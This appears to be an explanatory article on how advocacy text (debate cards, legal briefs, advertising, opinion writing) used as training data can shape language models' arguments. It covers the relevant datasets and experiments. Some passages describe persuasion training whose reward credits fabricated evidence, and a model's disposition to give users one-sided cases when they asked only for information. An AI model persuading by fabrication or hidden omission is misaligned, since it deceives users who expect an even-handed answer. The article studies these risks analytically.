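# Advocacy text as training data and how it shapes the arguments of language models

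## What advocacy text is and how a model learns from it

Advocacy text is writing meant to win an audience over to a side chosen in advance. Examples include legal briefs, advertisements, newspaper opinion columns and the evidence files of competitive debaters. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write by learning to predict very large collections of text, which include advocacy alongside encyclopedias, manuals and many other kinds of writing. Some researchers also train models on advocacy deliberately, usually to make them better at summarising or constructing arguments. Either way, a model may pick up an advocate's skill, an advocate's habit of leaving things out, or both.

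### Advocacy, inquiry and lying

An advocate starts with a conclusion and then gathers evidence for it, whereas an inquirer gathers the evidence first. Competitive debaters, for example, present evidence in cards, each with a one-sentence claim (the tag) above an excerpt from a source. They often write the tag first and then look for a source that fits, as Roush, Shabazz and colleagues (2024) explain in *OpenDebateEvidence*, which describes a collection of more than 3.5 million debate documents.

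The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce distinguished genuine inquiry from "sham reasoning", which aims to make a case for a conclusion fixed in advance (Haack, 1995). He predicted that where sham reasoning becomes common, people come to see reasoning as "mainly decorative". Haack, a philosopher of science and law, was criticizing advocacy that passes for inquiry in research. Her criticism applies less to a lawyer's brief, because its readers know whose side the lawyer is on.

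A neutral summary also leaves things out because it is shorter than its source, but its writer tries to give each finding the same relative weight it has in the source, whichever side it helps.

Advocacy differs from lying because an advocate need not assert anything he believes to be false. Lawyers in American courts may not lie, but apart from specific duties of candour they need not volunteer facts that hurt their client. Roush and colleagues similarly describe almost all debate evidence as truthful, though debaters may have left out important information that did not help their argument. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), who trained models to persuade in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, distinguish two forms of dishonesty, fabrication, which introduces evidence that is not in the supplied record, and misrepresentation, which distorts evidence that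 is.

Propaganda is harder to define because people use the word for almost any advocacy they dislike. In a stricter sense, it means a sustained campaign, usually by a state or a political movement, that hides its source or keeps rival accounts from the audience. Such a campaign can include truthful posters as well as forged documents.

Suppose a city's transport engineers study a new bus lane. They find that bus journeys are 8% faster and car journeys 5% slower, and they call the overall effect uncertain. Five writers then use their report.

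| Form | How the writer uses the report |
|---|---|
| Neutral summary | A librarian writes that bus journeys became 8% faster and car journeys 5% slower, and that the engineers call the overall effect uncertain. |
| Debate card | Under the tag "Bus lanes cut travel times", a debater pastes in the engineers' findings and highlights only the words about the 8% gain for reading aloud. |
| Legal brief | A lawyer for shopkeepers who want the lane removed writes that the city's own engineers found car journeys 5% slower and could not confirm any overall benefit. |
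| Advertisement | The bus company paints "Now 8% faster" on its buses. |
| Opinion column | A columnist grants drivers their 5%, calls it a fair price for buses that run 8% faster, and never mentions that the engineers were unsure. |

Every figure in the table matches the engineers' report. The debater and the bus company don't mention drivers, and the court brief leaves out bus passengers. The columnist mentions both groups but leaves out the uncertainty.

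*One-sided arguments* (Van Laar, 2005) defines precisely when an argument omits enough to be one-sided. A protagonist defends a claim against an antagonist, who may challenge it. Suppose the protagonist claims that the lane is a success because buses are 8% faster. The antagonist can question the reason (are buses really 8% faster?) or the link from reason to claim (why would faster buses make the lane a success?), unless she already accepts it. At any point in the exchange, the argument is one-sided if she can still challenge some reason or link, or if she has challenged one that the protagonist has not yet supported.

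A driver who trusts the engineers' figures would accept the reason but dispute the link, so the argument is one-sided for him. The same sentence is complete for a passenger who already believes that bus speed matters most. Whether a text is one-sided therefore depends on its reader and on how far the discussion has gone.

Van Laar considers a one-sided argument fallacious only when the arguer claims to have won while challenges are still open. Nobody can answer every objection in advance, and people discover objections by exchanging incomplete arguments. Van Laar's example is the case American officials made in 2002 that Saddam Hussein was rebuilding a nuclear weapons programme. Vice President Cheney presented thousands of seized tubes, supposedly destined for uranium centrifuges, as irrefutable evidence. Nuclear scientists thought the tubes were too narrow, too thick and too long for centrifuges,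 and the tubes seemed suitable for rockets.

### What restrains an advocate

On this account, one-sided argument is tolerable because somebody can answer it. Battersby and Bailin, who want a less combative theory of argument, write that the adversarial model makes the opponent responsible for pointing out relevant objections that an arguer ignores. In the bus-lane lawsuit, the city's lawyer would promptly read the 8% figure to the court.

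The next restraint on advocates is the judge. In an American jury trial, competing advocates present the evidence while a judge holds them to proper conduct, as Haack (2003) describes in *Trials and Tribulations*. The judge also decides what the jury may hear. Since a 1993 Supreme Court ruling, federal judges have had to screen expert testimony for reliability as well as relevance.

Duties of disclosure apply before anyone argues. During discovery in American civil cases, each party must hand over relevant evidence that the other requests. *Rediscovering Discovery Ethics* (2023) argues that lawyers must restrain their partisan zeal at this stage because the court needs the facts to decide the case, and that, with few exceptions, advocacy begins only once the facts are out. This is a claim about what lawyers owe the court, and many fall short of it. Competitive debate teams also practice disclosure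 by publishing the evidence they use on a public wiki so that opponents can prepare.

The last restraint on advocacy is the audience's awareness of it. Jurors know that the lawyer in front of them works for one party, a heading marks a newspaper column as opinion, and people recognize the message on the side of a bus as advertising. People who know they are hearing an advocate can discount what they hear and wonder what has been left out.

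Haack doubts that adversarial trials are the best way to establish facts, especially scientific ones. By the spring of 2002, DNA tests had cleared more than a hundred American prisoners. In a 1983 Texas case, the Supreme Court let a jury hear psychiatrists predict that a defendant would be dangerous, although the American Psychiatric Association had reported that two in three such predictions are wrong. The majority trusted cross-examination and opposing witnesses to expose weak testimony. Justice Blackmun, dissenting, thought they were extremely unlikely to do so when the witness has an expert's authority. *The Duties Of Advocacy* (2006) also points out that advocates rarely have equal standing or resources. Even two well-matched advocates can miss a third position. A cycle lane might serve the street better than either a bus lane or none, but neither side in the lawsuit has a reason to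 mention it.

These four restraints help even though they are imperfect, but a training corpus can include an advocate's text without any of them. The opponent's reply and the judge's ruling are separate documents, which may be missing from the corpus or appear millions of pages away. Most of the evidence that lawyers exchange in discovery never reaches the public web. Software that extracts an article from a web page can drop the word "Opinion" above it.

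A real case is the collection of debate evidence that Roush and colleagues re-released in July 2026, after removing 26 columns of data to protect debaters' privacy. The removed columns included the opponent, the judge, the round and the debater's report on it. The text of every card is unchanged, and so is the column recording whether the affirmative or the negative side read it. The collection still has cards from both sides, but to match a card with the cards that opponents read against it, a user now has to search the debaters' public wiki for the same text. The side column preserves some of what the audience knew, provided that whoever trains a model includes it with the card.

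### How the training stages work

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The model reads text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually followed. The penalty is about 0.7 for a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. Over trillions of tokens, the procedure makes small adjustments to the model's internal numbers to lower the penalty. The calculation has no term for truth or fairness, so it treats "Now 8% faster" and the librarian's summary as equally good targets.

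It might seem to follow that a model learns only wording and nothing about the people behind it. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues otherwise. People write documents to achieve goals, and a system that can work out what sort of writer produced the opening of a document will predict the rest of it better. Training therefore favours models that infer the likely writer's beliefs and aims from the text alone, and Andreas surveys evidence that models do so and that the inference shapes what they write next. In idealised form:

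P(next words | context) = Σ P(writer | context) × P(next words | writer, context)

The sum runs over the kinds of writer who might have produced the context. No network literally computes this sum, but it shows how the fourth restraint might partly return. A model that can identify a text as a brief has information that a juror also has, but the formula gives no reason to expect the model to discount the brief's claims.

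Later stages of training turn a model that predicts documents into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example outputs, such as good answers to users' questions. Fine-tuning uses the same arithmetic as pretraining but differs in the choice of examples. If a developer fine-tunes a model on winning briefs, it learns to produce more text like them.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output, some procedure gives it a numerical reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely, so the model needs no examples to copy. Wei and colleagues reward persuasion directly. Their model plays a prosecutor in historical London criminal trials, while a second model plays a juror and outputs its probability of conviction after each message. The reward is the juror's final probability minus its starting one, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.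 Moving the juror from 0.1 to 0.6 adds 0.5 to the reward, whether the prosecutor used sound or invented evidence.

Most developers cannot measure a listener's beliefs for every answer, so they often use a reward model, a separate model trained to score outputs, typically from people's choices between pairs of answers. Developers use the scores as the reward in reinforcement learning or to pick the best of several outputs. If the people choosing tend to prefer the more convincing answer, the reward model will learn to give convincing answers higher scores, and training or selecting with those scores will favor convincing answers too.

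### Ability and disposition

A model could learn two things from advocacy text, an ability and a disposition. The ability is to make a strong case for a bus lane when asked to. The disposition is to argue for or against the lane even when asked only what it did. A model could have the ability without the disposition, just as a barrister who argues well in court may not do so at dinner. The ability is useful to someone who wants help with a speech, but the disposition does harm because a user who asked for information has no reason to suspect advocacy.

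The idealised formula suggests why the two could differ. A request for the shopkeepers' brief puts nearly all the weight on writers who are lawyers, so the quality of the brief depends on how well the model has learned to imitate them. A bare question about the lane spreads the weight over everyone who writes about bus lanes, in proportions that depend partly on the corpus. If most of them were campaigners, the answer would lean their way. This prediction applies only to pretraining, and fine-tuning or reinforcement learning could overturn it.

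Experiments on other behaviour also found a gap between what models recognise and what they do. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) examined whether models register what a person wants when sharing something, such as recognition for a finished project or an evaluation of it. A simple classifier could read the person's intent from the internal activity of all six models tested, and the information was already present in versions that had only been pretrained. Yet three of the six did not act on it by default. Wei and colleagues found a similar gap in persuasion. Training a model to detect fabrications better did not reliably make it persuade more honestly. Neither experiment tested pretraining on advocacy text, but both count against inferring what a model will do from what it can recognise.

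Models can also acquire dispositions from training text that never states them as instructions. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports this effect in several open models, including one with only 1.7 billion parameters.

A one-sided disposition can take two forms. A model may have a slant, meaning that it favours the same side of an issue however the user words the question. Or it may favour neither side overall but still build a one-sided case for whichever answer it starts with, praising the lane in one response and condemning it in another. The second model would look balanced when averaged over many responses, though each reader would have received only half of the engineers' findings.

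Ability and disposition therefore need separate tests, and the following sections present the evidence on each in turn. A researcher can test ability by telling the model to argue for the lane and measuring how far readers' opinions move. To test disposition, the researcher asks what the lane did, in many wordings and without requesting a case for either side, then checks whether the answers mention the drivers' 5% and the engineers' doubt.

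## Competitive debate evidence as training data

Most advocacy text contains only what the advocate chose to use. A piece of debate evidence, called a card, also includes the passage the debater chose from, marked to show which words the debater used and which they skipped. Researchers can compare the selection with the passage, and they can also train models on cards because debaters publish them in bulk.

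### The parts of a card

The card format comes from American policy debate, in which two teams of two argue for and against a policy proposal on a topic that stays the same for a whole school year. Judges often decide rounds on technical details of the evidence, so teams collect as much as they can and read it aloud very fast. Debaters once cut passages out of magazines and glued them to physical cards. Today a card is a section of a Word document. The bus-lane card would have these parts:

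| Part | Purpose | In the bus-lane card |
|---|---|---|
| Pocket | Names the speech that the card belongs to | First affirmative speech |
| Hat | Gives the broad type of argument | Advantages |
| Tag | States the claim in the debater's words | "Bus lanes cut travel times" |
| Citation | Identifies the source | The city's transport engineers, with the year, title and link |
| Full text | Reproduces an excerpt from the source | All three of the engineers' findings |
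| Underlining | Marks the passages that matter to the argument | The sentence about bus journeys |
| Highlighting | Marks the words to read aloud | "bus journeys are 8% faster" |

Roush and colleagues call the tag a biased summary of the excerpt. They also describe the underlined words and the highlighted words as summaries, made of words selected from the source, and note that both lean towards supporting the tag.

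One card in the dataset has the tag "Biodiversity loss causes human extinction". The excerpt, by a staff writer, begins "As the sixth mass extinction event accelerates around the world". The debater skipped "event" and "around the world" when highlighting, so the judge hears a sentence that begins "As the sixth mass extinction accelerates humans", which the journalist did not write, although every word comes from the article.

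### What the rules let a debater leave out

The National Speech & Debate Association's *High School Unified Manual* (2026) contains the evidence rules for most American high-school debate. Distortion means adding or deleting words in the written evidence so that the author's conclusion changes significantly, for example by removing a "not". Added words also count as distortion if they are not in brackets. A debater who distorts evidence, cites something that the source does not contain, or cannot produce the source on request loses the round and faces disqualification from the tournament.

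For some offences, a debater loses the round but is not disqualified from the tournament. One is clipping, which means skipping words while claiming to have read everything highlighted. Another is using an ellipsis that is not in the original. A third is presenting a straw argument, a view that the author describes only to refute it, as the author's own.

Debaters don't have to present evidence in a balanced way. They may choose which parts of a quotation to read as long as the entire text is available to examine, according to the National Speech & Debate Association's *LD, PF, and Policy Debate Evidence Rules*, a guide for judges. The bus-lane card is therefore legal, because the drivers' 5% and the engineers' doubt are on the page even though nobody reads them aloud. It is up to the opposing team to notice them. The team can point them out in a speech at no risk, but if it formally accuses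 the debater of distortion and the judge disagrees, it loses the round.

College rules are broader. The National Debate Tournament (2026) tells participants to follow the American Forensics Association's *AFA Code of Standards*, which counts quoting out of context and "omitting salient information" as distortion. College opponents could therefore accuse the bus-lane debater of leaving out the drivers, but they might not succeed, because the code presumes that evidence is ethical if it has a complete source, no internal omissions or unmarked additions, and no direct contradiction in the text immediately before or after it.

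A researcher with a large file of cards could look for some of these breaches but not others.

| Breach | Could the card itself reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Words added to or deleted from the source | No. The "full text" is the debater's own copy, so a checker has to find the original. |
| Evidence that does not exist | No, for the same reason, though a missing citation is a warning sign. |
| Clipping | No. Highlighting shows what the debater planned to read, and only a recording shows what he did read. |
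| Straw argument | Sometimes, if the excerpt runs on into the author's refutation. |
| Ellipsis | Partly. The dots are visible, but only the original shows whether the author wrote them. |
| Omitting salient information | Often, by comparing the highlighted words with the rest of the excerpt. If the debater stopped copying just before an awkward paragraph, the card gives no sign of it. |

The data format is therefore most useful for studying omission, which high-school rules mostly permit, and least useful for catching forgeries, which carry the heaviest penalties under those rules. Comparing highlighting with full text could also test whether a model quotes fairly. Roush and colleagues say their dataset includes some cards with words that debaters inserted. They believe there are no more than 200, but give no method for the estimate. None of the 19 columns in the current release records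 whether an opponent or a judge ever objected to a card.

### From DebateSum to OpenDebateEvidence

*DebateSum* (Roush and Balaji, 2020) presented an early dataset of 187,386 cards. The cards came from summer camps where thousands of students and coaches prepare evidence for the coming season and release it publicly. They cover seven yearly topics from 2013 to 2020, including domestic surveillance, immigration and arms sales. On average, an excerpt has 520 words, of which the debater underlined 198, and a tag has 14 words.

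OpenDebateEvidence is much larger because it adds the evidence that teams post on the public wiki during the season. It has 4.83 million rows, 3.51 million of them with full text, covering 2014 to 2022. About two-thirds come from policy debate, and most of the rest come from Lincoln-Douglas debate, a one-on-one format that puts more weight on moral philosophy. Hugging Face, which hosts the dataset, delisted it for about two months over debaters' privacy before the July 2026 re-release.

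Most of the rows are repeats because useful cards pass from team to team, and every use creates a new row. Roush and colleagues discarded incomplete rows and then removed cards whose highlighted text was nearly the same as another card's. About 693,000 of 2.63 million cards remained. The biodiversity card had a duplicate count of 122.

Roush and colleagues suggest using the duplicate count as a rough proxy for quality, since good evidence spreads. But evidence spreads among debaters because it helps them win, and a card with an exaggerated tag may help a great deal. Training a model on the raw file would repeat the most popular claims many times. For pretraining, Roush and colleagues recommend the deduplicated version, which has 756,178 rows in its current release.

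The dataset labels cards by side, with 56% of the labelled rows negative and 44% affirmative. A corpus with equal numbers of each could still lean heavily one way politically, because the labels don't record political positions. "Affirmative" means only that a team supported that year's proposal, which was to curtail surveillance in one year and to increase engagement with China in the next. Negative teams can attack a proposal from the left as easily as from the right, and Roush and Balaji note that many popular arguments are philosophical critiques, sometimes of the state itself, that work on any topic. Top-level debate has increasingly rewarded teams that cite fields such as critical theory, poststructuralism and feminism. As a result, Roush and colleagues report a strong left-wing bias in the evidence, although some left-wing traditions, such as anarchism, are relatively absent.

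The side labels may also contain errors. In the sample row that Roush and colleagues print, the pocket is the first negative speech but the side is affirmative. The card was in the file of a team debating the affirmative, so the label may record that team's side, which is not always the side the card supports. One row cannot show how common such mismatches are.

### Learning to write the tag

The main training task for these datasets is to produce the tag from the full text. In the experiments by Roush and colleagues, a model receives an excerpt and an instruction to act as a policy debater and summarise the argument as a tag. For the bus-lane card, it would read all three of the engineers' findings, and the correct answer would be "Bus lanes cut travel times". Fine-tuning makes those five words more likely and anything else less likely, including an accurate sentence about drivers.

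A model learns some useful skills this way, since it has to find a central claim in 500 words of prose and state it in about 14. It may also learn to state claims without the source's qualifications.

The excerpt also does not determine the tag. The debater often chose the claim first, but the model has to guess it from the text. Another team could have filed the same engineers' report under "Bus lanes slow drivers down". A model trained on both cards would learn to give each tag some probability, but it would have to pick one each time it wrote a tag.

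How much bias a model learns from the task depends on how often tags overstate their sources, and neither dataset includes that figure. Many excerpts are themselves advocacy. An example card in the paper cites a sociologist's article on the crisis of global capitalism to support the tag's claim that capitalist accumulation causes extinction. If the article makes that claim, the tag is a fair summary of a one-sided text.

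The data can also be used to train models to predict from the text which words debaters underlined. Roush and Balaji trained three models to do this without showing them the tag. The best, Longformer, scored 60.2 on ROUGE-1.

ROUGE counts the words that a generated summary shares with a reference summary. For ROUGE-1, precision (P) is the share of generated words that also appear in the reference, and recall (R) is the share of reference words that also appear in the generated summary. The score combines them, usually multiplied by 100:

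ROUGE-1 = 2PR / (P + R)

ROUGE-2 does the same for pairs of adjacent words. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, even if other words come in between.

Longformer's score of 60.2 on this measure is modest, since a program that underlined every word of an average-length card would score about 55. It would have perfect recall and a precision of 198/520.

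When the reference is a tag, the measure has a more serious problem. Suppose the reference is "Bus lanes cut travel times":

| Generated summary | Words shared with the tag | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Bus lanes cut travel times | 5 of 5 | 100 |
| Bus lanes lengthen travel times | 4 of 5 | 80 |
| Bus lanes cut travel times for passengers but lengthen them for drivers | 5 of 12 | 59 |
| Bus journeys became 8% faster, car journeys 5% slower, overall effect uncertain | 1 of 12 | 12 |

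The summary with the opposite meaning scores higher than both fair summaries. Mentioning the drivers lowers the score by 41 points, even when the rest of the sentence repeats the tag exactly. A high score therefore shows that a model writes like a debater, and the model scores best by omitting whatever the debater omitted.

### What the fine-tuning experiments found

Roush and colleagues fine-tuned three open models, Mistral-7B, LLaMA3-8B and LLaMA3-70B (B stands for billions of parameters). Their most successful method for the largest model was LoRA, which keeps a weight matrix W fixed and trains a small correction AB to add to it. A and B are thin matrices with far fewer numbers to learn than W.

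Fine-tuning with LoRA on 10,000 cards raised LLaMA3-70B's ROUGE-1 score from 33.8 to 37.2 and its ROUGE-2 score from 14.1 to 15.8. Perplexity, the exponential of the average penalty per token, fell from 45.7 to 27.3, which means the average penalty fell from about 3.8 to 3.3. The amount of data also seems to matter. LLaMA3-8B's ROUGE-1 score barely improved in the standard LoRA run, from 25.4 to 25.7, but reached 32.2 after training on a million examples.

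They also had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, grade 1,000 of the summaries for general quality and for "support quality". For the support score, GPT-4o received the excerpt and the summary and was told to act as a policy debate judge and score how well the summary supports the document's argument, not how well the document supports the summary. "Bus lanes cut travel times" could score very well on that question. LoRA raised LLaMA3-70B's support score from 7.5 to 8.1 out of 10. When expert debaters also graded summaries, their support scores correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.74, which is evidence that the model judges much as debaters do, but not that either was checking for fairness to the source.

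A comparison with commercial models suggests that the ROUGE gains partly reflect style. Versions of Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude without debate training scored 32.5 and 31.2 on ROUGE-1, below the fine-tuned LLaMA3-70B. But the judge model rated their general quality higher, at 8.5 and 8.7, compared with 8.2 for the LLaMA model.

However, some of the improvement may reflect a general gain in summarising rather than bias. LLaMA3-70B with LoRA also improved on BillSum, a set of American bills with summaries, from 50.2 to 54.6, and on a set of one-sentence news summaries from 46.5 to 48.2. This explanation assumes that the same debate-trained model produced these scores, as the paper implies.

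In a separate test, models classified cards as affirmative or negative. Fine-tuning with LoRA on 10,000 examples raised LLaMA3-8B's accuracy from 79.5% to 85.3%. Even with some wrong labels, a card's text evidently contains a good deal of information about its side, which fits Andreas's view that language models can infer a writer's aims.

Some of the published numbers are hard to trust. Roush and colleagues report results for four versions each of Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B: the original and one for each of three fine-tuning methods. For all eight, the ROUGE-1 score on BillSum is exactly 17.0 points higher than the score on debate cards, with identical error bars. Independent measurements on two such different datasets would be very unlikely to differ by the same amount every time. The LLaMA3-70B figures do not have this pattern. Training on tags predictably makes a model's output more like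 tags, but the size of the effect needs an independent check.

The problem is worse for pretraining. An appendix reports that models pretrained on OpenDebateEvidence did better on three other datasets, but five of the twelve rows in its table repeat average scores that appear elsewhere in the paper for a different model or dataset. For instance, the row for a pretrained Mistral-7B on DebateSum has the same scores as a fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B. The table therefore cannot support any conclusion about the effect of pretraining on debate evidence.

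None of these experiments tested whether the fine-tuned models would answer like debaters when asked an ordinary question, such as what the bus lane did. Roush and colleagues always asked for a tag, a summary, or a classification of the card.

### Can models judge the quality of a card?

A developer who wants a model to learn the skill without the exaggeration might train it only on the best cards. To allow this kind of selection, Roush and colleagues had a language model annotate 85,600 cards with 25 fields. The fields include the author's credibility, the type of evidence, the strength of the reasoning from evidence to claim, how well the card would hold up against likely replies, and an overall grade from 1 to 10.

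According to Roush and colleagues, debaters first check whether a card says what its tag claims. None of the annotation fields they describe records this directly, though the one for strength of reasoning comes close. Several others, such as offensive value and the best speech in which to read the card, measure usefulness in a round. Selecting the cards with the highest grades could therefore favour effective advocacy over faithful use of sources. Roush and colleagues also warn that nobody has checked the annotations against expert judgment at scale.

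*ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to take that warning seriously. It tested eleven models on 46 argumentation tasks drawn from 33 datasets, including one built from OpenDebateEvidence. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, did best overall. It scored 0.66 out of 1 for identifying the perspective of an argument, 0.60 for finding arguments and their parts in a text, 0.56 for analysing reasoning and 0.48 for assessing quality. Its score for writing arguments was 0.87, but that figure measures similarity to a reference text, so it has some of the same weakness as ROUGE and is not comparable with the others.

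Judging the quality of arguments was generally the hardest skill for the models, and larger models were only slightly better at it. When Mistral-22b was asked whether one argument was better or worse than another, it answered "better" in 89% of cases. Results on reasoning varied widely by task. Given a few examples, Llama-3.3-70b scored 0.91 at choosing which of two assumptions connects a reason to a claim, but only 0.51 at naming the fallacy in a sentence.

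The newest models in ArgBench date from 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since, so these scores do not show the limit of what models can do now. Ajjour and colleagues did not test the annotations of debate cards, but their results are a reason to have experts check a sample of those annotations before anyone uses them to filter a corpus.

ArgBench also gives a hint about what models learn from argumentative data in general. Ajjour and colleagues fine-tuned four models either on writing counterarguments or on all the other tasks, then paid people to rate the models' counterarguments from 1 to 5. Mistral-22b, the best of the four, scored 3.5 both for opposing the original argument and for being well argued when trained on the task itself, but 2.8 and 2.7 when trained only on the other tasks. In the other three models, too, quality of argument fell further than opposition. Without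 training on the task, the models were slightly better at taking the other side than at giving good reasons for it. Training on tags might widen that gap, since a tag usually states a position while the reasons are in the excerpt.

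## Legal briefs, marketing copy and opinion writing as training data

Briefs, advertisements and newspaper columns, unlike debate cards, rarely reproduce the source passages their writers selected from. They are also much more common. Any large web crawl collects advertising and opinion writing, while a developer has to seek out debate evidence.

### Briefs and judicial opinions

A legal brief sets out a client's argument for a judge. Its headings are usually full sentences, and a judge who reads only the table of contents should be able to follow the argument to the outcome the lawyer wants. *BRIEFME* (Woo, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025), a test of how well language models help with writing briefs, includes an example from the Supreme Court. The main heading is a claim that asking jurors about the news coverage they have seen is vital to a fair trial in a famous case. The subheadings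 give three reasons: biased jurors threaten the right to a fair trial, the American Bar Association has long regarded such questions as a way to find them, and modern media make the questions more important. A debate card has only one claim and one excerpt, so a model could learn much more about building a long argument from briefs than from cards.

A judicial opinion explains and defends a decision, and Woo and colleagues note that it tends to present the outcome as the natural result of the law. But the judge has heard both sides before writing it, and the opinion normally states the losing side's main arguments and answers them. A judge who disagrees may publish a dissent alongside it.

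Datasets described as legal text, or even as legal argument, often consist of judicial opinions. *LAMUS* (2026), a corpus for studying legal argument, has 2.9 million labelled sentences, all from Supreme Court opinions issued since 1921. *Attribution analysis of legal language as used by LLM* (Belew, 2025) compares older legal language models, including one trained on about 3.4 million court decisions. Training on such text exposes a model to legal reasoning, but mostly that of judges, who are supposed to weigh both sides.

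### The duty to disclose adverse authority

The American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which most states have adopted in some form, forbid lawyers to lie. Rule 3.3 also requires a lawyer to tell the court about a statute or earlier decision that is directly adverse to the client's position, a duty that debaters and advertisers don't have. It applies only if the statute or decision comes from the controlling jurisdiction, the lawyer knows of it, and the opposing lawyer has not already disclosed it.

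Suppose the state's highest court once upheld a bus lane much like the one the shopkeepers want removed. If the city's lawyer misses that decision, the shopkeepers' lawyer has to cite it herself. She may then argue that it does not apply, perhaps because the other street was wider. She may stay silent about a similar ruling from another state, because it does not bind the court, and about the 8% gain for bus passengers, because it is a fact and not a legal authority. She must volunteer all the material facts only when the other side is absent, such as when she applies for an emergency order without notifying the city.

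Briefs contain many passages explaining why an unfavourable precedent should not decide the case. Debate cards seldom do this, because debaters leave the opposing evidence to the other team. A model that learned lawyers' habits along with their style might disclose adverse law but omit some adverse facts. No experiment has tested this, and this pattern would be hard to notice from citations alone.

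Professional rules also affect the language of briefs. *Pile of Law* (Henderson, Krass and colleagues, 2022) explains that judges sanction lawyers who use racist epithets, and that opponents have a reason to complain about them. But these rules allow subtler bias. Some lawyers may even feel obliged to use a stereotype when it could help a client, for instance in an immigration case or when defending someone accused of sexual assault. A filter that looks for offensive words would not catch such an argument.

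### How much of the open legal corpora comes from lawyers

Henderson and colleagues assembled Pile of Law, a dataset of about 256 gigabytes of text from 35 sources, including contracts, statutes and regulations. *The KL3M Data Project* (Bommarito, Bommarito and Katz, 2025) describes another large collection, chosen so that developers could use it without breaching copyright or contracts. It includes RECAP, an archive of federal court records. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of openly licensed text of many kinds, including court decisions.

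| Corpus | Court opinions | Records that may include briefs |
|---|---|---|
| Pile of Law | 79 of 256 gigabytes (31%) | 72 gigabytes (28%), in which filings are mixed with docket entries |
| KL3M | 17 of 1,348 billion tokens (1%) | 71 billion tokens (5%), in which parties' filings are mixed with courts' own documents |
| Common Pile | Decisions from two large collections | None named |

The figures in the right-hand column are upper limits. A docket entry is a clerk's note that somebody filed something, and a filing can be a routine request for more time, so briefs could make up most of the 28% in Pile of Law or very little of it. The dataset's Supreme Court dockets and filings do include briefs, but they come to only about 2 gigabytes, less than 1% of the total.

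Copyright may explain part of the difference. Judges' opinions are in the public domain, but a private law firm may own the copyright in its brief. Kandpal and colleagues selected only public-domain legal texts, and their corpus contains rulings without the arguments that led to them. Bommarito and colleagues also tried to avoid copyright problems but included RECAP, so this aim does not always lead to the exclusion of filings.

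### What BriefMe found

Woo and colleagues collected about 3,700 briefs from Supreme Court cases argued between October 2017 and March 2024. They turned them into three tasks:

| Task | What the model or search program receives | What it has to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Argument summarisation | A section of a brief without its heading | The heading |
| Argument completion | A table of contents with one heading missing | The missing heading |
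| Case retrieval | A passage with a citation hidden, and 24,525 court decisions | The decision that the lawyer cited |

An OpenAI model, o3-mini, graded the headings from 1 to 5, following guides to legal writing. Woo and colleagues had first recruited human experts, but the experts often disagreed and some appeared to have used AI. One of the researchers, with a legal background, then reviewed the ratings without knowing their source and judged the model's fairer than the experts'.

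GPT-4o's headings averaged 4.3 for summarisation, and the lawyers' own averaged 4.0. The test set excluded headings that o3-mini had graded 3 or lower, which raised the lawyers' average. On 168 briefs published in February 2025 or later, after the models' training data ended, GPT-4o again scored 4.3 and the lawyers scored 3.5. Memorised briefs therefore cannot explain the result. In the guided version of argument completion, where a marker shows where the heading is missing, GPT-4o also scored 4.3 and the lawyers scored 3.9.

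These grades measure advocacy more than fidelity. The grader commonly faulted the lawyers' headings for unpersuasive wording and weak links to the headings around them. Woo and colleagues also used SummaC, an automatic measure of how far a text supports its summary. GPT-4o scored 34.8 and 29.9 on its two versions, below the lawyers' 38.0 and 35.5, though several other models scored above the lawyers. GPT-4o's lower scores are only weak evidence that its headings went further beyond the text, because SummaC rewards copying and may penalise a fair paraphrase. A random sentence copied from the section scored about 90 on the second version.

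Fine-tuning on real briefs lowered the headings' summarisation grades by about 6% on average. Gemma-2-9b, for example, fell from 4.1 to 3.7. A likely reason is that the models' headings already scored higher than the lawyers', so learning to imitate lawyers lowered their grades. A developer who wants persuasive headings may therefore gain little from fine-tuning on more briefs. The experiment does not show whether the models learned the skill from briefs in pretraining or from quite different writing.

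Performance was much worse when a model had to decide what an argument lacked. The realistic version of argument completion doesn't show where the gap is. Llama-3.1-70B, the only model tested this way, reported a missing heading in all 100 tables of contents, but if every table had a gap, a model that always reported one would have scored the same. It chose the right level for the heading in 86 cases and the right place in 18. The headings it wrote for those 18 places scored 2.8 on average. The test may explain part of the failure, because a model could suggest a useful heading that the lawyer hadn't written and get no credit.

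The case retrieval task tested search programs instead of chatbots. The best program put the cited decision among its first five results 31.5% of the time. In a review of 80 searches where both leading programs failed, more than three-quarters had turned up at least one case on a similar topic. So the score is low partly because several precedents can support the same point.

These tests used language models from 2024, and today's models are far stronger. The results are most useful for distinguishing two abilities that writing a brief combines. The 2024 models could easily put a given argument persuasively, but they had difficulty noticing what the argument left out. A model needs the second ability to argue fairly, because it can't mention a consideration it hasn't noticed.

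### What marketing copy aims at

Marketing copy has to get a particular reader to click, sign up or buy, often in very few words. *LLMs for Customized Marketing Content Generation and Evaluation at Scale* (Liu, Haque and colleagues, 2025) describes a system developed at Amazon in which Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, writes search ads. Headlines had to be under 30 characters. In an online comparison, the model's ads got up to 9% more clicks per view than ads made from templates.

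Reviewers rejected about 2.8% of 150,000 generated ad texts. About half the rejections were for irrelevance, 22% for being too specific and 14% for overclaiming. There was no category for leaving out a drawback, so reviewers could not reject an ad for being one-sided.

The law is somewhat stricter. The US Federal Trade Commission expects advertisers to have evidence for factual claims before they publish them. It also treats an omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. Vague praise, such as "the best coffee in town", is usually allowed because nobody takes it as a statement of fact. The bus company needs data to support "Now 8% faster", but it probably doesn't have to mention drivers, since its customers are deciding whether to take the bus.

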